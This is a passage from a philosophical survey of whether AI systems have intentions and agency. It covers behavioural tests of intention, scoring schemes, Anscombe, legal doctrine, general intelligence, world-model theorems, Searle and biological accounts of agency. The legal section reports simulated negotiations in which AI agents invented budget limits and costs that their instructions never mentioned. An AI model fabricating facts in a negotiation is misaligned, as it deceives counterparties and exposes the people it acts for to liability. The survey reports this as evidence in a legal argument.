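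The same test makes a thermostat appear to have intentions. If someone warms the room with a fire, the thermostat turns the heating off, so by the behavioural definition it intended the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. AlphaGo has no input for telling it that victory is assured, so it would go on playing as before. But an investigator can give it a similar position where the stones it was attacking are already off the board. If it now plays elsewhere, that is evidence that it had intended to capture them. A narrow program can therefore pass this test for the steps of its plan even when nobody can run the test for its final goal.

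### Scoring intention by degree

Cano Córdoba and colleagues are concerned with investigations after an accident. They compare what a system did with the behaviour most likely to cause the event and the behaviour least likely to cause it:

intention quotient = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Each term is the probability of the event. They call the denominator the scope of agency, because it measures how much the system's choices could change that probability. If the most dangerous driving would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.9, the safest with probability 0.1, and the car's own driving with probability 0.7, the scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. Over a whole journey, moments when the car had more influence count for more.

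Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on an icy road after a parked truck blocks its view. They require a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 to count the collision as evidence of intention. The accident alone was inconclusive, with a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18. They then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Averaged over 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope was 0.50, which met both thresholds. Of two other cars tested in the same kinds of scenario, one had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention, and the other stayed near 0.53 even after 100 scenarios.

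A high quotient doesn't show whether a collision was intended or a side effect. A car rushing a patient to hospital might come close to the maximum chance of hitting someone without intending to. Ward and colleagues' test would separate the two cases. If the collision were going to happen anyway, a car that intended it would no longer have a reason to speed, but the car with the patient still would. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also say they can offer only incomplete evidence, because they have no access to the system's beliefs. A car whose sensors had missed the pedestrian could have the same quotient as one that had detected him.

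The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, is meant to help people decide how much supervision a system needs. Judges would score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight of consequences
- volition, meaning action that it starts without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through interruptions
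- coherence between its means and its ends

The average determines a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest keeping systems at level 1 or 2 where the context calls for it. Developers could do this by, for example, limiting a system's memory or the length of its plans.

They illustrate the test with a hypothetical system that drafts and revises commercial contracts for a lawyer. They place the system at about 3.0 but don't give its score on each dimension. They call the test "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark", and nobody yet knows whether different judges would agree. If a judge took one point off one dimension, the contract system would fall to 2.8 and drop a level.

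Averaging causes a deeper problem, because a system that scored 4 on every other dimension and 0 for purpose would average 3.2 and reach level 3 despite having no stable objective. In Bratman's account, foresight can't make up for having nothing to be committed to. The average is therefore a poor measure of intention, though the five separate scores may well help someone decide which powers to restrict.

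### Knowing what one is doing and why

A system could satisfy most of these definitions without knowing what it was doing. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the classic source for the objection that intentional action requires such knowledge. She holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and that the question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." A man who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's, saws a plank intentionally but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank. Anscombe adds that he knows what he is doing without having to watch himself, which she calls practical knowledge.

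In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney use her account to argue that AI systems lack intentional agency. People learn to give reasons among others who understand and can challenge them. An AI system may produce a convincing explanation, but Zhang and Varshney regard this as a simulation of giving reasons.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts set the requirement aside in *The structure of intentional action*. They measure how intentional an action is using only data about behaviour and surroundings, such as how strongly past actions predict the next one. This may be useful for comparing animals and machines, but it does not answer Anscombe's objection.

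A better reply draws on Anscombe's own example of a shopper. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change the basket, but if the detective's record doesn't match it, the detective should change the record. The list and the record may contain the same words, so the difference lies in how each man uses them. Practical knowledge is therefore at least partly functional. A software agent has something like it if its plan lists replacing the date function as the current step and, on finding the old function still in place, the agent changes the file rather than the plan. Its log of completed steps is more like the detective's record.

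Whether an agent knows why it acted is harder to establish, because it might invent a reason afterwards. Suppose it reports that it restarted a server to free memory. An investigator can recreate the situation with the memory already free and see whether the agent still restarts the server. If it usually doesn't, its answer to "Why?" has some support. This applies Ward and colleagues' test to the agent's explanation.

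Neither AlphaGo nor the thermostat has a description of its own actions that it could use in this way, so by Anscombe's stricter standard they have no practical knowledge, even if they have goals. But she did not always apply that standard. She thought it natural to ask why a cat is crouching and to answer that it is stalking a bird, though the cat can't express any knowledge of what it is doing. It is just as natural to ask why AlphaGo made a move and to answer that it did so to capture the stones in the corner.

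Zhang and Varshney would probably object that a machine can't take part in giving reasons because it isn't conscious. That objection depends on a separate premise about consciousness, which the shopper's example doesn't establish. Anscombe's challenge shows that pursuing a goal is not enough for intentional action in the full sense, but a functional definition can include much of what is missing.

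### Intention in law

In several areas of law, courts judge intent by a person's outward behaviour, without trying to establish what the person was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed an intention to sell. Gervais and Nay take such cases as evidence that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility. American statutes already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" with no human review at the time. These contracts don't require general intelligence, since a program that only places orders can make one.

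The law's idea of intention is also broader than Ward and colleagues'. In American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a person can intend a harm without wanting it if he knows it is substantially certain to follow. If Bob knew that his fire would destroy Alice's car, a court could treat the damage as intentional even though it was a side effect.

Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat some conduct by AI systems as intentional under particular legal doctrines. Courts would consider five factors: how much the system decides for itself, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system might meet the standard in a civil case but not in a criminal one. The court would attribute the system's conduct to the company behind it, much as courts hold employers liable for what employees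 do at work, and the system would not become a legal person able to own property or sue.

They illustrate the need for this with 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One AI agent had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents invented budget limits and costs that their instructions did not mention, although nobody had told them to deceive. A human negotiator who did the same within the scope of his authority would generally bind his employer.

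The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that present AI programs lack human-like intentions, and worry that companies might escape liability wherever the law requires an intention. They propose holding the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. A court might presume that they intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or ask whether they took reasonable care. In some cases it might hold them liable regardless of care.

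The two proposals often lead to the same result. If a company should have foreseen that its negotiating agent would invent a budget limit, it is responsible under both. The results may differ if the company took every reasonable precaution and the agent lied anyway. Gervais and Nay could still attribute a deliberate lie to the company, which might expose it to the heavier damages that courts award for intentional wrongs, while a standard of reasonable care might excuse the company.

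Attributing intention has an advantage in areas such as fraud, where the legal claim depends on a state of mind. Elsewhere, calling an act "intentional" adds less. Three of Gervais and Nay's factors (reliance, the difficulty of explanation and the riskiness of the setting) have little to do with what a system was aiming at. A program could count as acting more intentionally just because nobody could explain it. If the factors don't prove a real intention, as Gervais and Nay accept, a stricter duty of care would often achieve the same result with less confusion.

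Both proposals leave responsibility with people and their organisations. Gervais and Nay reject criminal guilt for machines because nobody can meaningfully punish a program, and would instead prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous programs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot, the court allowed claims against the developer to proceed. Gervais and Nay read the decision as depending on the product's design and on whether the company could foresee that users would become dependent, so the court did not have to decide whether the chatbot intended anything. Both proposals make a company answerable for an AI agent because the agent acts on the company's behalf, whereas critics of agentive wording fear that it shifts blame from companies to machines.

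## Whether agency requires general intelligence

Some critics of agentive wording deny that present AI systems are agents, because none has general intelligence. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) divides AI into two types. A domain-specific system is useful only for the kind of task its makers had in mind, so a program that manages the cooling of a data centre, for example, can't put together a music playlist. A universal system, or AGI, would learn and think abstractly for itself, and would have creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. Rehak puts every existing system, including large language models, in the first group. He argues that until an AGI exists, what any AI system does comes mainly from its designers' choices.

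### The case for requiring it

Rehak points out that people set an AI system's purpose from outside. Its behaviour is deterministic unless developers build in randomness, as they did with ChatGPT. If the system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator changes it. He concludes that calling it an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy it for their own purposes.

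A critic can strengthen this argument by explaining why breadth should matter. A woman playing Go can stop because the building is on fire, or lose on purpose to cheer up a child. She can weigh winning against her other aims, so it makes sense to say that she has chosen to win. AlphaGo can't compare winning with anything else. Its developers chose the game, the aim and the training method, so any explanation of why it plays to win must end with them. On this view, a goal belongs to a system only if the system could have put it aside for something else, and that takes knowledge of more than one domain.

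Weighing one aim against another does distinguish a person from AlphaGo, but it doesn't require general intelligence. A mouse does it when it abandons a piece of cheese because it smells a cat. A self-driving car, which can only drive, balances safety against speed and comfort.

Tracing a system's behaviour back to its designers doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones either. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, report its developers' view that it played better as they removed human input. The developers' decisions explain why AlphaZero plays to win, but not why it prefers one move to another. An AGI would also have developers who chose its structure and training, so a critic who says AlphaGo isn't an agent because it had designers would have to say the same of an AGI, or find another reason to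 exclude AlphaGo.

Rehak does offer other reasons. He says agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility.

Breadth is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intention of one's own. A spider can do little except spin webs and catch flies, but it doesn't take instructions from anyone. A language model that can discuss any subject may get all its goals from its users. Narrow systems can also have internal representations. AlphaGo represents the stones on a board, and Chai and Railton describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering around it. Narrow systems can compare alternatives too, as a Go program does when it evaluates many legal moves before selecting one. Rehak could answer that a deterministic program was never going to select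 a different move, but the same would be true of a deterministic AGI. Conscious decisions don't obviously depend on breadth either, since an animal with few abilities may well be conscious.

Of these conditions, only responsibility is clearly connected to breadth. Someone has to understand a good deal about people's interests and the rules they live by to be answerable for harming them, and a system that knew only Go would understand none of this. But toddlers and dogs act without being responsible for what they do, so responsibility seems to be a condition for moral agency rather than for agency in general.

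Rehak's definition of AGI makes the connection with agency look closer than it is. The definition includes motivation and consciousness, so an AGI would have much of what he requires of an agent. It doesn't follow that a system without broad competence must lack motivation and consciousness.

### Generality as one scale among four

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores AI systems separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5.

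Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. A system at level 1 can carry out a single task by itself. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but relies on people for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects. Intermediate powers add one point and comprehensive powers add two. A system that can only observe scores 0.

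At level 1 of goal complexity, a system pursues a single goal directly. At level 2, the single goal takes a complicated sequence of actions. At level 3 the system can divide a goal into subgoals, at level 4 it can balance and order many of them, and at level 5 it can generate its own goals without limit.

A system at generality level 1 has mastered one task, such as a single game, and a system at level 2 has mastered a closely related set of tasks. Level 3 covers several domains that call on different cognitive abilities. Level 4 covers most domains of human cognitive work, and level 5 covers all of them.

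| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models date from 2022 and 2024, and current ones would probably score higher, but the profiles still show that a system can be high on one scale and low on another. The Waymo car has the highest scores for autonomy and efficacy, although it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 covers far more subjects than the car but can't do anything in the world unless a person acts on its answers. AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude, although Claude is more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't score a thermostat, but by their rules it would get 3 for efficacy, two points more than AlphaGo, because it heats a real room.

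Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nevertheless count generality among the "core constitutive properties of AI agency", though they admit that not every definition they survey mentions it explicitly. They may mean only that an agent must have some generality. If so, a single skill is enough, because level 0 means being unable to perform any task. But they also describe AI agents as acting "across multiple domains", which sounds more like level 3. That standard would exclude AlphaGo, which they call a specialised agent, and the Waymo car, which has more autonomy than either language model. Neither reading requires an agent to reach level 4 or 5, where general intelligence would begin.

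A specialised system is unlikely to cause trouble across many parts of the economy, so rules for one sector may be enough to govern it. Regulators therefore need a record of how general an agent is, but that doesn't make generality a condition for being an agent.

Other recent accounts leave it out. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements:

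- The system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment.
- It must pursue goals through planning over several steps.
- It must keep track of the state of its environment between interactions.

An ordinary thermostat fails because it only reacts, while a robot that plans its route around one warehouse could pass. Bent calls the degree to which a system has such features "agenticness", and reserves "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting. Rehak could accept that a system has high agenticness and still deny that it has agency.

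Chai and Railton describe agency in terms of representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy, all of which a system can have to varying degrees. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as people remember how limited it is. They say the same of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. In their account of evolution, simple agents came first, and flexible problem-solving developed along with more sophisticated forms of agency. If they are right, some organisms were agents long before any had general intelligence.

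### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He holds that ChatGPT can succeed at tasks, and even "learn" to do them better, without being intelligent.

Floridi's slogan depends on a demanding sense of "intelligence", close to the human kind. By Legg and Hutter's definition, any system that achieves goals in several environments has some intelligence, so an agent would have none only if it never succeeded. Floridi's view is more plausible if it means that a system can pursue goals successfully without thinking as people do. If so, agency doesn't require general intelligence of a human kind.

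*The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023) objects that ChatGPT doesn't improve by itself, calling it "a hugely expensive real-time engineering exercise" that wealthy companies constantly monitor and direct. This objection is close to Rehak's argument, and it is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT directs its own learning. It applies less well to a software agent that works through a hundred steps with no engineer watching. It also concerns independence rather than breadth of ability, since a company could supervise an AGI just as closely.

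*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes Floridi's claim that language models lack intelligence, and also questions whether they are agents. It proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". *From AI to Octopi and Back* criticises Floridi and J. W. Sanders's earlier criteria for agency, which were interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity. It argues that an octopus's tentacle meets all three but is not an agent. Neither objection makes agency depend on general intelligence. The octopus itself is presumably an agent, and it can't do most of the cognitive tasks that people can.

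### What it takes to pursue many goals

Even if agents don't have to be general by definition, agency and generality may be hard to separate in practice. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to pursue enough different goals over several steps must have learned how its environment works.

They assume a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see its current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model, in their sense, is a sufficiently accurate estimate of these probabilities.

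The agent is given a goal and always responds to the same circumstances in the same way. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals and can include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's maximum failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence.

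The theorem says that an investigator who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out each probability, P, with an error of no more than:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70 per cent of the time. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

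The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two alternatives. For example, the robot succeeds if it presses a green button and the door opens on at most k of its next ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door opens on more than k of them. When k is 6, green has a 35 per cent chance of success and red has 65 per cent, so a good agent presses red. When k is 7, green has a 62 per cent chance, so it presses green. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten, even though the robot has never reported a probability. The proof needs the agent to be good at only n goals of this kind, not at every possible goal.

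The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only has to achieve its goal with its next action. If one button opens a door 90 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the agent should press the first. It would make the same choice if the figures were 60 and 10 per cent, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can estimate them, even roughly, from such an agent's choices. An ordinary thermostat can likewise do its job without a model of how fast the room warms up.

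AlphaGo looks far ahead but has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It has a model of its environment anyway, because its search uses the rules of Go to work out the position after each move. A system can therefore have a world model without being general.

"General" in the paper's title also refers only to the ability to achieve many goals within one environment, which is a much weaker sense than in "artificial general intelligence". A robot that could carry out any sequence of tasks in a single warehouse would qualify, even if it could do nothing outside it.

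The agent also doesn't have to know the probabilities of rare events accurately. When n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, or five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain a world model, not whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows.

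The method was also tested on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe, provided the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The investigator can ask the robot to choose between making the door open several times in a row and having it fail to open once. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the probability of three openings in a row is 0.34, which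 is better than the 0.3 chance of a single failure, but the probability of four is only 0.24. A perfect agent will therefore choose three openings over one failure, but one failure over four openings. From these two choices, the investigator can tell that the door opens between 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

Oddly, as Cifuentes acknowledges, the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the agent can do no better after its first choice than move at random, which works because it has unlimited time. It can also achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities.

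The theorem bears on Rehak's claim that present systems have no internal representation of their situation. If a system can flexibly pursue long goals in an environment like these, its choices must at least contain the information in a world model. Rehak could reply that this isn't what he means by a representation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous. People use it for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and even a rule for choosing actions may implicitly contain one.

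Agency and breadth are linked in practice, but only to a limited extent. Once a system has an accurate model of an environment, it has much of what it needs to pursue other goals there, including goals it was not trained on. A software agent that learned to carry out long and varied tasks across an office's computers might therefore become able to do much of the office's work. That example extrapolates from a theorem about much simpler environments. The argument also applies only to systems that already pursue many goals, so it gives no reason to deny that a system with one goal is an agent.

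### Whether "narrow" still describes language models

Rehak calls language models narrow and rejects the label "general purpose" as misleading marketing. A model will respond to almost any prompt, he says, but judging whether the response is useful often takes a lot of contextual knowledge, and many responses are platitudes or fabrications. This criticism concerns the reliability of models rather than their breadth. The same language model can now fix software, translate a contract and plan a journey, so "narrow" no longer describes it well, even if its work is poor. Whether it counts as general depends on how many tasks it must be able to do, and how well.

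Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt tests of human abilities to measure AI systems in ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
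- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that AI systems were "narrower than well-educated humans overall", though far better at some specific tasks. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these 2025 scores are not a guide to the latest systems.

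An average can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every area, because a severe deficiency in one can impair a person's overall functioning. It compares averages that give different weight to weak areas. On the geometric mean, for example (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5 would get zero because it scored zero for memory storage. Like Legg and Hutter, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence by success across many goals and environments, but it argues that any single number for this would be arbitrary. It also argues that a system can have a great deal of general intelligence and still make mistakes that few people would.

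According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition based on human tests leaves out autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system might therefore score 100 per cent without ever starting a task of its own.

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems are already generally intelligent. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge one another's, from conversation and problem-solving. They find that language models often perform at the level of human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

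Philosophers objected to the comment in the discussion under Daily Nous' blog post about it, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin cited the lookup table as proof that right answers are not enough for intelligence. He argued that we may infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we have reason to think their behaviour is produced in much the same way as ours, and that we have no such reason with a computer. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with humans, yet dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which may not mean the same thing.

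Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, but insist that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, questions this because he finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If he is right, general intelligence requires agency. This doesn't imply the converse, that agency requires general intelligence, so a simple agent such as the sponge larva is compatible with his view.

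The dispute over whether current models are general does little to settle whether they are agents, although Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models tend to be easier to describe in terms of beliefs. If Chen and colleagues are right, Rehak could no longer say that there is no AGI in their sense of the word, but companies would still set the models' purposes and modify them when they failed, so his case against calling them agents would be just as strong. If Hendrycks and colleagues' stricter standard is right and no current model meets it, a language-model agent can still find the fault on the invoice page, try a repair, and try another if the first fails.

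## Whether agency requires life, consciousness or goals of one's own

Some philosophers and biologists would not call even a fully general AI system an agent. They hold that an agent needs more than competence, such as thoughts with a meaning of their own, a body that maintains itself, goals that nobody else gave it, or consciousness.

### Meaning of its own

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines sitting in a locked room with a stack of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, he has received a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program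 is never enough by itself for understanding or any other kind of intentionality.

Block's lookup table counts only against definitions that ignore internal processing. Searle's Chinese room argument, if it works, also counts against definitions that specify the processing, because a man could carry out the specified steps and still understand nothing.

Defenders of AI replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Searle argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, even though the whole system would then be inside him.

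That answer assumes that Searle must understand anything the system understands. But suppose he memorised a chess program in the same way, with the moves coded as meaningless symbols. He might beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing chess. An observer could predict his next symbol by supposing that something was trying to trap the queen, even though Searle wasn't. His ignorance therefore doesn't show that the system has no aims. He could say that the observer merely attributes these aims to it, but he would need a further argument for that.

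The example also relies on an intuition about a man shuffling paper. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimate how long a person would take to do by hand the arithmetic that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, uses to summarise a short essay. At ten seconds per multiplication and 40 hours a week, it would take about 500 million years. They doubt that intuitions about a room remain reliable at that scale.

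Searle doesn't predict that machines will fail at anything. He says that even if a robot's cameras sent symbols into the room and the symbols that came out moved its limbs, the man inside would still understand nothing. If a robot behaved just like a person, he thinks it would be rational to credit it with intentionality until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. He also allows that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry.

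Searle argues that the intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Philosophers say a thing has derived intentionality when it is about something only because people give it that meaning. They contrast this with the original intentionality of thoughts. A shopping list is about eggs because the shopper meant eggs, but her thought about eggs doesn't need a reader to give it meaning. By this standard, AlphaGo's calculations are about Go only because people treat the numbers as positions on a board. Barandiaran and Almendros place language models one step further from original intentionality, because the models' meaning comes from texts that people wrote.

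Dennett replies that human intentionality is derived too, from natural selection. He describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, which enters a certain state when a coin of the right size and weight drops in. That state means that a quarter has arrived, so if a worthless metal disc triggers it, the machine has made a mistake. If someone moves the machine to Panama and uses it to collect a local coin of the same size and weight, the same state means that the local coin has arrived, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that our brain states also get their meaning from their function, which was given to them by natural selection rather than by an owner.

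A critic can object that natural selection has no thoughts, so our thoughts can't get their meaning from it the way a shopping list gets its meaning from the shopper. This is a fair objection to the word "derived". But the critic then accepts that a process can explain how something came to have thoughts without giving those thoughts their meaning, and the same might be true when the process involves a designer. A couple may have a child because they want an heir for the farm, and the child's thoughts about the farm are still her own. AlphaGo's estimates also differ from a shopping list in that they guide its moves whether or not anyone reads them.

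The same is true of a thermostat, and Searle would take that as a refutation, because he thinks the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. To reach a conclusion about agency, he would also have to claim that only something with original intentionality can act.

### Keeping oneself going

Other critics start from biology. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews existing definitions and finds that they share the idea that an agent does something by itself according to certain goals or norms. The paper derives three conditions for agency from this idea.

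An agent must have individuality, meaning it must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A living cell makes its own membrane, so it has a boundary whether or not anyone observes it. One argument for this requirement is that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would need another observer to draw its own boundary, and so on without end.

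An agent must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics on what influences what may not help either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way. The difference is that the diver changed the conditions under which she and her surroundings interact:

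dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. The first two lines are symmetrical, since the system and its environment affect each other. The third applies only when the system itself changes one of the conditions. The diver uses her muscles to leave the edge, and then gravity pulls her down.

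The last condition is normativity. The activity must serve a norm that comes from the system, so that the system can succeed or fail by its own standard. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Serves its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in sugar by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
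| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium meets all three conditions because of how it is organised. Each of its chemical processes depends on another, helps keep another going, and would run down on its own. This network of processes marks the bacterium out as an individual. Because the network can collapse, some things are good for it and others bad. Swimming towards sugar helps sustain it.

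Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, because a network of habits or of patterns in the brain might sustain itself in a similar way to a living thing. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk uses their conditions for agency to argue that some systems made up of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

A thermostat fails the conditions on individuality and norms. Its maker supplied its boundary, its owner chose the temperature, and a cold room does not harm it. AlphaGo fails for much the same reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models also fail both conditions, because people keep the models running and training imposes the models' standards from outside. The two researchers think a model partly meets the condition on activity when its own output shapes what it does next, as happens in a software agent.

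Part of their evidence is that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it. This is no longer true, since software agents now test and correct their own work. But the main point still holds, because an agent that fails to repair the invoice page doesn't start to break down, whereas a bacterium that can't find food dies.

It is less clear why an agent's own survival should matter so much. A hunger striker is still an agent, though her strike may kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that she is preserving her identity as a campaigner, but a looser definition of self-maintenance makes it easier for software to qualify as an agent. A program that sold translations to pay for its server, and stopped running when the money ran out, would depend on its own actions to keep running, even if it could do nothing but translate.

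### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would say that the translation program only imitates an organism. A cell manufactures itself. Its genes specify the enzymes that read them, so it has no equivalent of software that can move between machines. Unlike a cell, a program needs no effort to persist, because people can store it, erase it and load it again. Jaeger accepts that a simulation could reproduce the dynamics of self-production, but he doubts it would capture everything a living thing can do.

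He also argues that organisms live in a "large world", where they have to work out what is relevant from scarce and ambiguous information, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" of data whose format someone else has defined. From this he infers that algorithms can't use common sense, deal with ill-defined problems or find new ways to represent knowledge.

The differences in manufacture show that a language-model agent isn't an organism, but the inference from them to limits on its ability has held up poorly. Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with Jaeger that language models aren't agents, report that the models have passed tests of common sense designed to be hard for them. An instruction to find out why an invoice page crashes is also ill-defined, because it leaves open which of thousands of files matter. Jaeger can call the agent's success at this task mimicry, but he then has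 to explain what real agency would have added to the repair.

### Whether the conditions depend on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can apply such conditions without first making choices that the system doesn't settle. They call these choices a reference frame. Because they treat adapting to circumstances separately from having a goal, they discuss four properties:

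- **Boundary.** If a man feels his way with a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model of a situation contains an agent can depend on which variables the observer puts in it.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle for ruling out trivial goals.
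- **Adaptation.** A program that follows a fixed rule responds to changing inputs, but its rule never changes. It counts as adaptive only if the observer is interested in the responses.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

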